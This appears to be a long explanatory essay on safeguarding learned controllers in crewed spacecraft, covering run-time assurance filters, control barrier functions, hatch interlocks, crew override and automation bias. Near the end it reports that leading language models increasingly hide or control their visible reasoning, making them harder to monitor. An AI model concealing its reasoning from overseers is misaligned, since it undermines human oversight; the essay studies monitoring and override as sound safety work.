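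On 29 July 2021, Russia's Nauka laboratory module docked with the International Space Station, and about three hours later its thrusters began to fire. Russian officials blamed a brief software failure that commanded the module to back away. The station, with seven people aboard, turned about one and a half times while thrusters on another module and a docked cargo ship fired to counter the motion. Controllers could not switch Nauka off right away, because it could receive commands only while passing over Russian ground stations. The firing apparently stopped when the propellant ran out.

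Both programs had been approved, and a backup running a copy of either one would have made the same mistake. Starliner was protected by engineers who had a radio link and two days to read code, which a crew near Mars could not count on. The station was protected by thrusters controlled by other computers and by Nauka's nearly empty tank. A valve that cut off Nauka's propellant after docking would have kept the false command from firing its thrusters, and it would work the same way if the command came from a neural network or any other source.

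### Backups from a different team

The Space Shuttle had a planned safeguard against this kind of error. Four of its computers ran identical flight software from IBM and compared their outputs, which protected the crew from a broken computer but not from a programming mistake. A fifth computer ran backup software that another company, Rockwell, had written separately. The backup did less than the primary software, mainly covering the climb to orbit and the return. The commander or pilot could hand control to it by pressing a button on the control stick, but no crew did so in the Shuttle's 135 flights.

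Adding a backup that runs a different program creates the possibility of a mismatch between the two. NASA called off the first Shuttle launch attempt, on 10 April 1981, because the fifth computer, which ran the backup program, could not synchronise with the other four. The cause was a small timing error that had about a 1 in 67 chance of occurring at each start-up.

Programs written by different people can also contain the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain, probably because the hard parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Two neural networks with different designs would likewise share any gap in the pressure records they were both trained on. A conventional backup is less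 likely to share a network's faults, because it works differently and has different developers. NASA adds that backups also need physical separation, because even different backups will all fail if their power runs through one conduit and something cuts it.

A backup can do the job much worse than the primary system and still get the crew home. If a Soyuz capsule loses its steering on the way home, it falls back on a ballistic entry, a steeper descent that puts higher g-forces on the crew and lands short of the target. That happened to the space station's Expedition 6 crew in 2003. They got home, but rescuers had no accurate position for them, and they had to wait in what NASA calls a survival situation. Russia then added a locating system, which worked when the Expedition 15 crew also came home on a ballistic entry.

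### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance, sometimes called a safety cage, applies the same idea continuously. A complex primary controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command. A simple monitor predicts the state the spacecraft would be in a moment later if it followed that command. If the predicted state is safe, a switching rule lets the command through unchanged. Otherwise, the rule sends a command from a verified backup controller. The cycle repeats, often many times a second.

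Engineers call a state allowable if it breaks no rule at the moment. The safe states are a smaller set, from which the spacecraft can go on obeying the rules indefinitely. For example, a 12 kg satellite with a thrust of 1 newton might be 1 metre from a space station and closing at 1 metre per second. Its state is allowable because it has not hit anything, but it is not safe because the satellite needs 6 metres to stop. The monitor must act while the spacecraft is still in a safe state.

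The team can define that set in advance with a formula, which is called explicit monitoring. In implicit monitoring, the computer instead simulates the backup controller from the predicted state and checks whether the spacecraft stays safe.

The strongest record for this arrangement belongs to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, which contains no AI. It monitors the aircraft's path over the terrain and, just after the point where a pilot would normally have pulled up, takes control, rolls the wings level and climbs at 5 g. Here the pilot, rather than an AI, is the complex component whose behaviour nobody can verify. The system entered the fleet in 2014 after more than three decades of research, and by 2023 it was credited with saving 13 pilots, according to Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming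 in Aerospace Control*. Its designers ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", with the system's purpose last.

Hobbs and Li regard run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify neural controllers, at least until engineers can prove more about the networks themselves. They cite ASTM F3269 as the first certification recommendations for it, although ASTM wrote that standard practice for uncrewed aircraft. Run-time assurance appeals to certifiers because it moves the burden of proof from the network to the monitor and backup. These are short conventional programs, so a reviewer can trace each line to a requirement and treat full MC/DC coverage as meaningful evidence, which isn't possible with a neural network. The network must still perform well, but safety no longer depends on it behaving correctly at every moment.

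The backup should have its own backups. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) describes four stages. Plan A is the primary controller. Plan B is a filter that corrects the primary controller and immediately hands control back. Plan C switches to the backup controller until a stated condition is met, for example until people have investigated odd behaviour. Plan D is a last resort, such as the "safe mode" in which many satellites turn their solar panels to the Sun and wait for help.

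### The smallest change that keeps the spacecraft safe

A switching rule is abrupt, since the network either has full control or none. Control barrier functions give a gentler version. The team writes a function h(x) of the spacecraft's state x, such that h(x) ≥ 0 in every safe state and h(x) < 0 outside. The function measures how much room is left. The filter then requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The room may shrink, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Among all the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the network's command. If the network's own command already meets it, nothing changes.

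Dunlap and colleagues apply this to a small craft approaching a larger one, with a speed limit that falls with distance:

v ≤ 0.2 + 4nr.

Here v is the speed in metres per second and r is the distance in metres. The target orbits the Earth at a rate n of 0.001027 radians per second, so 4n is about 0.0041. The speed limit at contact is 0.2 metres per second. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), a study of learned docking controllers, counts any faster arrival as a crash.

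The barrier function is the unused part of the limit, h = 0.2 + 0.0041r − v. Take γ as 0.1 per second, a value chosen only for this example, and ignore the small accelerations caused by orbital motion. For a 12 kg craft flying straight at the target, the condition becomes a cap on the forward thrust F in newtons:

F ≤ 12 × (0.1h − 0.0041v).

At 100 metres and 0.3 metres per second, h is 0.31 and the cap is 0.36 newtons. If the network commands the full 1 newton, the filter reduces it to 0.36. A switching filter that looked one second ahead would have passed the full thrust for three seconds and then braked. At 100 metres and 0.6 metres per second, h is 0.01 and the cap is −0.017 newtons, so the craft must already be braking gently. If the network commands harder braking, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

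Researchers choose these constants, and even closely related studies use different ones. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) uses a slope of 2n instead of 4n and measures distance from a 10-metre docking radius.

| Distance | Limit with slope 4n | Limit with slope 2n, from 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 4.3 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| 100 m | 0.61 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
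| 10 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

Flying exactly at the speed limit from 1 kilometre away takes about 12 minutes under the looser rule and 20 under the stricter one. The multiples of n in these rules come from the fallback orbits, closed ellipses on which a craft can coast around the target without using fuel. On the simplest of these, the craft passes its nearest point, at distance b, at a speed of 2nb. A slope of 2n just allows that orbit, while 4n leaves room for tilted ones. The backup controller in the 2021 study steers for the nearest ellipse, where the craft could stay indefinitely.

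The study compared four filters by simulating a craft that started 9.85 kilometres out under an aggressive controller that ignored the limits. All four kept the craft safe. Switching with a safe set defined in advance was the fastest to compute. The smallest-change filter took about 3 times as long, and the two filters that simulated the backup controller took 11 and 13 times as long. The switching version of those two also showed "chattering", a rapid flipping between the aggressive controller and the backup, which on a real craft would wear out valves and waste fuel.

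### Fourteen limits at once

A spacecraft flying near another must obey several kinds of limit. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme (STARS) trained neural networks to inspect and dock with satellites, and built filters to limit their actions. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that enforces 14 constraints at once. Several concern motion and require the craft to keep clear of the other one, slow down as it approaches, stay nearby and not turn too fast. Others protect the craft's own systems by keeping sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun, the battery charged, the temperature within bounds and the antenna able to reach the ground. Another requires that the craft, if it lost power, would drift past its neighbour without hitting it.

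*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) points out that giving each hazard its own monitor puts one constraint ahead of the others when a spacecraft is about to break several. For example, a monitor that turns a camera away from the Sun might turn the solar panels away too. The barrier version instead looks for one command that meets every condition at once. A limit on total fuel did not fit this form, so STARS enforced it with a switching rule. Sometimes no command meets every condition, so someone must decide beforehand which limit gives way. The prototype control screen in STARS lets an operator rank the constraints.

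Processors that survive radiation are often a decade behind ordinary ones, so computing time was a concern. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed a network together with filters that enforced six constraints. On a radiation-tolerant board, the network and the fastest filter together typically took 0.15 milliseconds, and the longest run took 2 milliseconds. A filter that needed a more general solver usually finished in a few milliseconds, but some runs reached the 60-second cut-off.

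According to the STARS overview, the networks and most of the filters always took less than 2 milliseconds on every processor tested, but the detailed timings include longer runs. On the commercial boards, where the team ran slower code, even the fastest filter usually took several milliseconds, and one run took 148 milliseconds. That is longer than the 100 milliseconds available to a controller that acts ten times a second. Before flight, a programme would have to explain that run or show that the craft stays safe if the filter misses a cycle. The longest observed times are also weaker evidence than the worst-case figure that NASA's guidance calls for.

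The programme also found that a network trained with the filter switched on, but without a penalty for triggering it, comes to depend on the filter in risky situations instead of learning to avoid them. The flight filter then has to step in far more often than its designers assumed.

### What has flown

Most of the STARS evidence comes from the ground. The team ran simulations, then flew small drones in a netted enclosure to reproduce the motion of satellites at a reduced scale. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes a second filter that kept the drones from hitting the walls or each other, so that researchers could try unverified software cheaply. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick played the untrustworthy controller on a platform that turns like a spacecraft, and the filter kept a laser representing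 a sensor's line of sight out of a forbidden cone.

Work has since moved to orbit, starting with attitude control, where a mistake may lead to a loss of power or communication but is unlikely to cause a collision. The University of Würzburg has controlled a satellite's attitude with a trained network. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) describes taking a learned attitude controller from simulation, through tests on a flight processor and real reaction wheels, to a test in orbit that grew out of STARS. The framework pairs a run-time filter with an "AI watchdog" that looks inside the network for signs that its performance is about to drop. Only the filter enforces a limit, though the watchdog might warn earlier.

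The closest thing to a test on a crewed spacecraft took place in an aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a barrier-function filter on a modified F-16 and flew 14 test scenarios in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-load and position. The filter blended the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, using a weight from 0 (all pilot) to 1 (all backup), and kept the aircraft within every limit. A human flew the aircraft, not a neural network, but the filter receives only commands, so the result should largely carry over. The 14 scenarios show that the method works on a real vehicle but give little evidence of how rarely it fails.

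Docking with people aboard is further off. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (September 2026), Meinert, Stadler and colleagues turned the European Space Agency's guidelines for close approaches into barrier functions, including one that confines the craft to a cone-shaped corridor. They tested these only in simulation, against a tumbling target.

### A door that will not close on anyone

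The hatch needs two safeguards, because its network can fail in two ways.

An ordinary pressure alarm provides most of the protection against missed leaks. If it sounds when the cabin falls to 85 kPa, false alarms should be rare, because without a leak the air would have to cool by 47 degrees to reach that pressure. With the 1 square centimetre hole, the alarm sounds after 15 minutes. That leaves 16 minutes before the pressure reaches the 70 kPa limit, and a sleeping crew needs 5. If the alarm and the crew together fail no more than 1 time in 100, they keep missed leaks within the allowed rate without the network. The network may still be worth having, since a warning ten minutes earlier saves air and gives the crew more time to find the hole, but the programme would not need to claim safety credit for it.

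To guard against wrong closures, the team can fit an occupancy interlock, such as a light beam that cuts power to the hatch motor when something is in the doorway. The network cannot override it because the beam's relay sits between the network and the motor. The team had allowed about 4 fatal closures in a billion hours. If the interlock fails 1 time in 1,000 and every wrong command that gets past it kills someone, the network can issue 1,000 times as many wrong commands, about 4 in a million hours, and still meet that limit. The failure-free running needed to show this falls from 82,000 years to 82, and the space station's 26 years of pressure records would cover almost a third of that.

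Testing the interlock is feasible. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 30 trials a day with a dummy in the doorway, that would take 100 days.

The gain from the interlock depends on it failing independently of the network. If 1 per cent of wrong commands come from a cause that also defeats the interlock, the chance that a wrong command gets through is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011, and the gain is about 90-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

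| Wrong commands whose cause also defeats the interlock | Gain | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000-fold | 82 years |
| 0.1% | 500-fold | 160 years |
| 1% | 91-fold | 900 years |
| 10% | 10-fold | 8,300 years |

If 1 per cent of wrong commands have a cause that also disables the interlock, an interlock that failed only once in a million times would raise the gain only from 91-fold to 100-fold. Money is better spent on separating the two systems, with different sensors, cables and power supplies. The shared fraction is also hard to measure. Showing by experience that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 wrong commands, and a decent network will not produce that many in the life of the programme. The team would have to force wrong commands on the ground, by cutting cables, filling the cabin with smoke and dimming the lights, and then argue that it had thought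 of every likely cause. Reviewers should press hardest on that argument, because the years of running needed as evidence depend on it.

### No safe place to fall back to

Every method described so far relies on a safe state to fall back to, such as the docking craft's ellipse or the F-16's level flight. Singletary and colleagues define their safe region as all the states from which the backup manoeuvre can reach such a fallback without breaking a limit. For the hatch, neither open nor closed can serve as that fallback.

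The interlock has this problem. Suppose debris punctures the hull and cuts the cable to the light beam. If the designers treat a dead beam as a blocked doorway, the hatch stays open during the leak, but if they treat it as a clear doorway, the hatch may close on someone. Loose objects cause a milder version of the problem. With the 10 square centimetre hole, air flows towards the leak through an opening 80 centimetres square at about 15 centimetres a second, carrying towels and paper into the beam just when the hatch needs to close. If this kept the hatch from closing in 1 leak in 50, it alone would exceed the allowance of 1 in 100.

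Changing the hardware may help more than a more sophisticated monitor. A closed hatch is dangerous partly because nobody can reopen it. Ten seconds after it shuts on the large leak, the pressure difference across the hatch is about 4 kPa, which produces a force of some 2,500 newtons, or the weight of 250 kilograms on Earth. A valve that lets air back through, together with oxygen masks on both sides, would make a mistaken closure less dangerous. The team could then let the software close the hatch when in doubt.

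### Monitors that believe bad sensors

A monitor checks the state that the sensors report. If the docking craft's range sensor reads 50 metres too far, the filter will enforce a speed limit at contact of 0.4 metres per second, twice the intended figure. A monitor that used the same wrong clock as Starliner's software would not have caught the error.

In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft ran into a satellite while trying to meet it without help from the ground. DART's collision-avoidance software relied on the same faulty estimates of distance and speed as its guidance, so it took no effective action. A monitor for a learned component therefore needs at least one source of information that the component does not use. Tests should also include failed sensors, which the work leading to the 2026 orbital test had not yet covered. Hobbs and colleagues list fault injection on real hardware among the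 work they still had to do.

### When the monitor is harder to write than the task

Singletary and colleagues call constructing safe sets perhaps the most fundamental problem in this kind of control. The problem is manageable when a spacecraft has plenty of thrust, but when thrust is limited, the exact calculation grows so quickly with the number of variables that it is impractical for a realistic vehicle. Dunlap and colleagues accept that a precise safe set for a complex system may be impossible to state concisely.

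Even a simple safety limit is easy to get wrong. The 2021 proof that the docking limit is always achievable requires the maximum thrust to exceed a certain value. As printed, the condition compares a thrust of 1 newton with an acceleration of 0.29 metres per second squared, and so appears to be met. But 1 newton gives a 12 kg craft an acceleration of only 0.083 metres per second squared, which is too low. The conclusion probably still holds, because the condition assumes a craft 10 kilometres away and moving at 41 metres per second, which a separate cap of 10 metres per second along each axis rules out. At the speeds the cap allows for a head-on approach, the craft needs only about 0.05 metres per second squared. The error still matters because a certifier would be relying on this formula.

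A filter normally keeps the craft well inside the safe set, but *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that docking requires the filter to work very close to the edge. A large margin can prevent docking, while a small one leaves little allowance for sensor noise.

All these constraints concern quantities that instruments measure, but no instrument measures whether an injured astronaut is in the leaking module. A monitor that checked for one would have to recognise the astronaut, which is the task the team wanted a learned component for. A medical assistant that suggests a diagnosis has the same problem, because a simple program that could tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one would make the assistant unnecessary. For tasks like these, engineers can limit what the AI's output is able to do, for example by letting the camera network hold the hatch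 open for at most ten seconds. With the large hole, the pressure would fall by about 2 kPa in that time, a loss the team can calculate in advance without knowing whether the network is right.

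## Giving the crew real power to overrule the AI

A crew member can look through the doorway to check whether the camera network is right about an injured astronaut in the next module, but no simple monitor can make that check. Clause 4.4.2 therefore requires that the crew be able to override automation manually, unless handing over control would cause a catastrophe. A team can show compliance by flipping a switch in a test, but whether the override would save anyone depends on the crew member using it.

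Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, although both had a working override within the pilots' reach. A faulty sensor reading made flight software push the nose down repeatedly, and a pair of switches between the seats could cut power to the motor it used. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed, and its safety analysis assumed that they would react within about four seconds. The second crew flipped the switches, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand. They apparently restored power to the motor for that reason, and the software pushed the nose down again.

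For an override to work, the crew must notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a different action, and have time to act. They also need a control that bypasses the AI and practice in using it.

### The 31-minute leak and the 3-minute leak

Suppose the hatch network reports no leak while air is escaping and the crew are asleep. The ordinary alarm, which does not use the network, sounds when the pressure falls to 85 kPa.

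| Condition | 31-minute leak | 3-minute leak |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Alarm after 15 minutes | Alarm after 1.5 minutes |
| Understand which module leaks | A ten-second trial closure shows it | The trial shows it, but the crew cannot push the hatch open again |
| Time | 16 minutes left, 5 needed | 1.6 minutes left, 5 needed |
| Control that bypasses the network | Hatch handle and a separate gauge | The same, but nobody reaches the handle in time |
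| Practice | Night drills can cover the whole response | Drills help only a crew that is already awake |

The large leak is easier to notice because its pressure drop would hurt the ears of anyone awake. The small leak lowers the pressure about as fast as it falls in an airliner's cabin after take-off, which many passengers sleep through. But the large leak is harder to act on because the crew must still work out which module has the hole, and both modules' gauges fall together while the hatch is open.

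They can find out without the AI by closing the hatch and watching the gauges on each side. With the small hole, the two readings differ by about 0.3 kPa after ten seconds, and a push of about 200 newtons still opens the hatch. With the large hole, the pressure difference is already too great for anyone to push the hatch open. The crew can therefore check the network's answer and still change their minds if the leak is small, but if it is large, closing the hatch to check commits them to keeping it shut.

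An alert crew might take half a minute to read the display, half a minute to account for everyone and half a minute to close the hatch. With the large hole, that would use all but a few seconds of the time left after the alarm.

The crew can overrule the network more easily when it closes the hatch and there is no leak, because the pressure is equal on both sides and anyone can reopen the hatch afterwards. Only a person in the doorway needs help within the half minute that the hatch takes to close, and the light beam protects them better than a colleague could.

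A manual control is useless without independent information. If the only pressure display aboard shows the network's own estimate, the crew have no grounds for disagreeing with it. NASA notes that safe and accurate manual flight requires tools such as telemetry, video and windows. For example, when a cargo ship punctured Mir in 1997, a cosmonaut was steering it by remote control from a television picture, and the radar that would have given him its distance was off.

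NASA also requires protection against accidental overrides to work after another part has failed, so an unguarded "open hatch" button beside a handrail would not pass.

Crews will have to get their practice almost entirely from drills. *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues) reports that the space station has averaged 1.7 anomalies a year needing urgent diagnosis by Mission Control, and 3 to 4 a year while it was new. At those rates, a 1,000-day trip to Mars would have about 5 to 11 such anomalies across the whole spacecraft, and quite possibly none involving the hatch.

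Realistic drills can leave a crew believing that the AI doesn't make mistakes. If the crew practise once a month with a network that errs 1 time in 100, they have a 72 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes in 33 drills. Trainers would have to plant wrong recommendations, and tell the crew in advance that some would be wrong. Time in space may also weaken the crew's skills. Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, describes a study at NASA's Johnson Space Center of how spaceflight affects a crew's ability to take over a simulated lunar landing.

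### Why a ranked list is not control

In July 1969 the computer guiding Apollo 11's lunar module was taking it towards a field of boulders. Neil Armstrong could have moved the landing point by clicking the hand controller, and the computer would have flown to the new spot. Instead, he took over choosing the path. He controlled the craft's attitude and set its rate of descent with a switch, while the computer still fired the thrusters, and flew on until he saw clear ground.

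Armstrong's method would meet the minimum in clause 4.5.1. Under that clause, choosing among courses generated by the automated guidance is not enough, because the guidance calculates them all from the same inputs. If it has the wrong position for the spacecraft, every course will start from the wrong place.

The same thing can happen with an AI that ranks options for the hatch. In the invented example, the network wrongly places the leak in the aft module, when the hole is forward. Its display offers three choices, best first:

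1. Bring everyone forward and close the hatch.
2. Close the hatch now, and have anyone left aft put on an oxygen mask.
3. Keep the hatch open and search the aft module for the hole.

A crew that could only pick from the list would make the wrong choice in all three cases. With the large hole, the top-ranked option shuts everyone into the leaking module, where the pressure would fall twice as fast. The right action, moving everyone aft, is not on the list, so ranking the options better would not help.

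The ban on menus appears only in NASA's explanation of a clause about flight paths, but the standard defines manual control as bypassing automation to control "a space system or operation" directly, and that includes a hatch. The list can stay on the display as advice, as long as the crew also have the handle, the gauges and permission to do things that are not on the list.

NASA does accept a limited set of commands in one case. When an uncrewed ship approaches a crewed one, the crew must at least be able to command it to hold, continue or break off the approach. These three commands can be enough because breaking off normally ends the danger, whatever has gone wrong with the uncrewed ship's guidance. The hatch has no command that normally ends the danger.

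### Starliner in 2024 and the lunar landers

Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. The capsule was meant to dock by itself, but during the approach it lost five thrusters and, for a time, full control of its motion. According to Scientific American, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, thinks this could easily have ended in disaster.

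Wilmore flew part of the approach by hand and later described the capsule's response as sluggish. His controls bypassed the automatic guidance but used the same thrusters, and the flight software had taken five of those out of use because they were not performing as expected. Mission Control asked Wilmore to take his hands off the controls while engineers reset the thrusters. Four of the five worked again, and the automatic system finished the docking.

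Manual flying kept the capsule steady enough for a repair, but people on the ground restored control by overruling the software's assessment of the thrusters, using data and commands the crew did not have. Near Mars, the crew would have needed that data and those commands on board.

NASA's safety panel found that the agency's failure to declare a mishap during the Starliner flight created confusion about who had the authority to make decisions, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The panel recommended making such declarations mandatory. NASA later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of manoeuvrability and the cost (decision reproduced in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner*, 2026).

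A March 2026 report by NASA's Inspector General found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether Starship, a lander due to put astronauts on the Moon, met the requirement for manual control. It also found that NASA's tracking showed the risk worsening. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), the auditors warned that automation might become the only way to land if the problem was not solved before the critical design review, and that SpaceX might then ask for a waiver. Blue Origin, which is building the other lander, had not yet made its key decisions on manual control.

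NASA set a precedent for a waiver when it gave SpaceX one for the Crew Dragon capsule. By then SpaceX had flown the cargo version for years, and about twenty cargo Dragons had returned safely. By the rule of three, twenty successes alone support only a failure rate below about 1 in 7, so NASA's confidence must have rested mainly on what engineers had learned about the vehicle from those flights. They will have much less of that knowledge about Starship. NASA requires one uncrewed demonstration by each company, and a single success is almost no evidence of how often a landing would fail.

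In a passage quoted by ArcaMax, the auditors called manual control part of "an essential crew survival strategy". They also asked NASA to review the Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed. In October 2026 NASA said it would certify the landers before the crewed missions, with the first landing still planned for 2028. A team that wants approval for a learned component should follow this case, because other programmes will cite the decision if NASA waives manual control for conventional landing software, and an AI is unlikely to get easier terms if NASA refuses.

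### What people do with a machine's advice

Experiments suggest that a person's performance changes when a machine is present, yet engineers often treat a person who checks the AI as a second, independent safeguard.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those working without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted other, fully reliable instruments, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

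Training reduces overreliance on automation less than one would hope. In a simulator study, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message while the other engine readings stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down.

Suppose the hatch network misses 1 leak in 100 and an attentive person alone misses 3 in 100. A safety team that multiplied these rates would expect the two together to miss 3 leaks in 10,000. But if people who have the network behave like the students with the aid, they will miss 41 per cent of the leaks it misses, or 41 in 10,000. Astronauts may do better, because they have far more training than students and more at stake. Even so, the team cannot assume that the crew's errors are independent of the network's, and should measure the two together.

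People can also trust automation too little. Hobbs and Li write that users tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake. In one study of ground-collision avoidance, a pilot said that a single error would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

NASA also rates as high the risk that a crew without real-time help will fail to deal with a critical malfunction on a Moon mission of more than 30 days or any Mars mission. In ten of the eleven crewed Apollo missions, astronauts relied heavily on Mission Control during a significant anomaly. Today more than 80 specialists, with over 600 years of combined experience, watch the space station's data, most of which the crew typically cannot see.

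Buckland and colleagues suggest that AI might help a small crew monitor the large volume of spacecraft data, while people do the diagnosis. That division makes sense, but the crew would then learn about the spacecraft mostly from the system they are supposed to overrule. The remedy is to give them access to the raw readings behind any alert and train them to interpret a few of the most important ones.

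Experiments with crews have studied communication delay more than AI. In one, three astronauts on the space station did some tasks with a 50-second delay each way in contact with the ground, and reported lower well-being, poorer communication and more frustration on those tasks. Tests of AI assistants in simulated Mars missions are at an early stage. Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson's *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* mentions one assistant, AI4U, that has been tested this way but not yet validated in real operations.

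### What crews say they want

Anderson asked astronauts and analogue astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on the ground, how much authority they would give an AI. She sent the survey to 123 people in two NASA offices. Twenty-seven began it, 25 finished, and about 30 per cent had flown in space.

No respondent favoured fully autonomous decisions. Most wanted the AI to act as an assistant under supervision. Nearly all wanted humans to be able to override it at all times, and all wanted to help develop and train the system they would fly with. Up to 84 per cent, depending on the scenario, wanted its decisions to be fully explainable.

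The survey is small. Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, but that assumes a random sample, and these people chose to reply. Even if a random sample of 25 included nobody who held the view, up to about 1 in 9 people in the wider population could still hold it. The survey also records preferences rather than behavior, and the students who followed a wrong aid would probably have said beforehand that they would check it.

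As severity rose, more respondents wanted an AI that was at least 99 per cent error-free, up to 92 per cent in one scenario. One error in 100 matches the hatch team's allowance for missed leaks. For unwanted closures, the same rate would trigger an attempt to shut the hatch more than once every two minutes, because the network makes a decision every second. A crew's requirement is therefore hard to use until someone defines what counts as one decision.

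The written comments vary more than the totals. One respondent would be more comfortable with an AI that outperformed humans, even if it could not explain every decision. Another said the acceptable risk depended on whether a person could step in before a wrong action did permanent harm, which is close to the time-to-effect test. One wanted the flight version frozen and identical to the ground version.

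Bensch and colleagues interviewed three astronauts and 12 spaceflight specialists, who were similarly cautious. One engineer wanted any tool used in operations to work every time, and an instructor would start an AI assistant in a support role and keep it out of spacewalks until it was reliable. Several said the case for using an AI depended on the destination. On the space station, astronauts have little reason to ask an AI when they can radio a trusted colleague, but on Mars the colleague's reply would come too late.

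### When the crew cannot judge the advice

A crew can check a leak warning against a gauge but often has no independent way to check an AI's diagnosis. Cheung, De Louche and Komorowski (2023), in *Artificial intelligence applications in space medicine*, cite an estimate that a crew of six on a 950-day Mars mission has about a 2.6 per cent chance of a medical condition that might require general anaesthesia. They expect AI to help crew members who have little medical training. They also warn that models trained on patients on Earth may not be valid in space, because weightlessness changes the body, astronauts differ from those patients and there are few medical records from space to train on.

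NASA and Google have tested an assistant for this purpose. In 2025, three doctors, one of them an astronaut, graded its handling of three simulated cases. They judged it 88 per cent likely to be correct for an ankle injury, 80 per cent for ear pain and 74 per cent for flank pain, which can be a sign of a kidney stone. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models would probably score higher. However, the assistant scored lowest on the complaint most closely tied to a known hazard of spaceflight, since weightlessness makes kidney stones more likely.

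Training helps people catch wrong advice, but even experts often miss it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were correct 80 per cent of the time when the rating was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to about 46. An astronaut with a short medical course is probably closer to the least experienced group.

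Untrained people may also fail to get good answers from a good model. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave written medical scenarios to about 1,300 people in Britain. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a comparison group using their usual methods. Some left out important details, and some did not take up a correct suggestion. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 95 per cent figure is out of date. The 35 per cent figure depends partly on the users, so a programme would have to measure it again with its own crew.

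Letting the crew overrule an AI can make decisions worse. Suppose a medical aid is right 90 per cent of the time and an astronaut working alone is right 40 per cent of the time. If the astronaut rejects one recommendation in five without being able to tell which are wrong, the pair will be right 80 per cent of the time. Overruling helps only if the astronaut has some information that the aid lacks.

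A programme can supply that information. For most illnesses a reply from Earth within the hour is soon enough, so a doctor there can give a second opinion. An ultrasound scan can confirm or rule out a kidney stone. The crew can also start with treatment that does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. None of this works for a cardiac arrest or a collapsed lung. In those emergencies the programme should acknowledge that the aid decides, hold it to the standard for software that acts alone, and drill the crew in the few procedures that cannot wait.

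### Whether explanations would help

Many of the survey's respondents hoped to judge the AI by its explanations. That could work for the two-neuron hatch network. When the version that doesn't account for cooling falsely reports a leak, the display can show the whole reason, which is that pressure is falling by 1.4 kPa a minute and the limit is 0.6. A crew member who sees that the calculation leaves out temperature, and that the cabin is getting cold, has found the fault. The explanation helps because it is the network's actual calculation and the crew can check the temperature with a thermometer.

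A language model's explanation is different because it is more output from the same model. It may describe how the model reached its answer, or it may be plausible but have little to do with that process. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing any reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It added that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

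A programme should keep the AI's written reasoning, because it sometimes exposes a mistake and investigators will want it after an incident. The programme should not count that reasoning as a safeguard in the hazard analysis. A test of one model's explanations is also weak evidence about its successor, which may be more accurate but explain itself less faithfully.

Even an accurate explanation can mislead the person who reads it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Reading an explanation also takes time, and a crew with the large leak has none to spare. One of Anderson's respondents suggested the sensible compromise of giving brief reasons during an emergency and keeping a detailed log for later.

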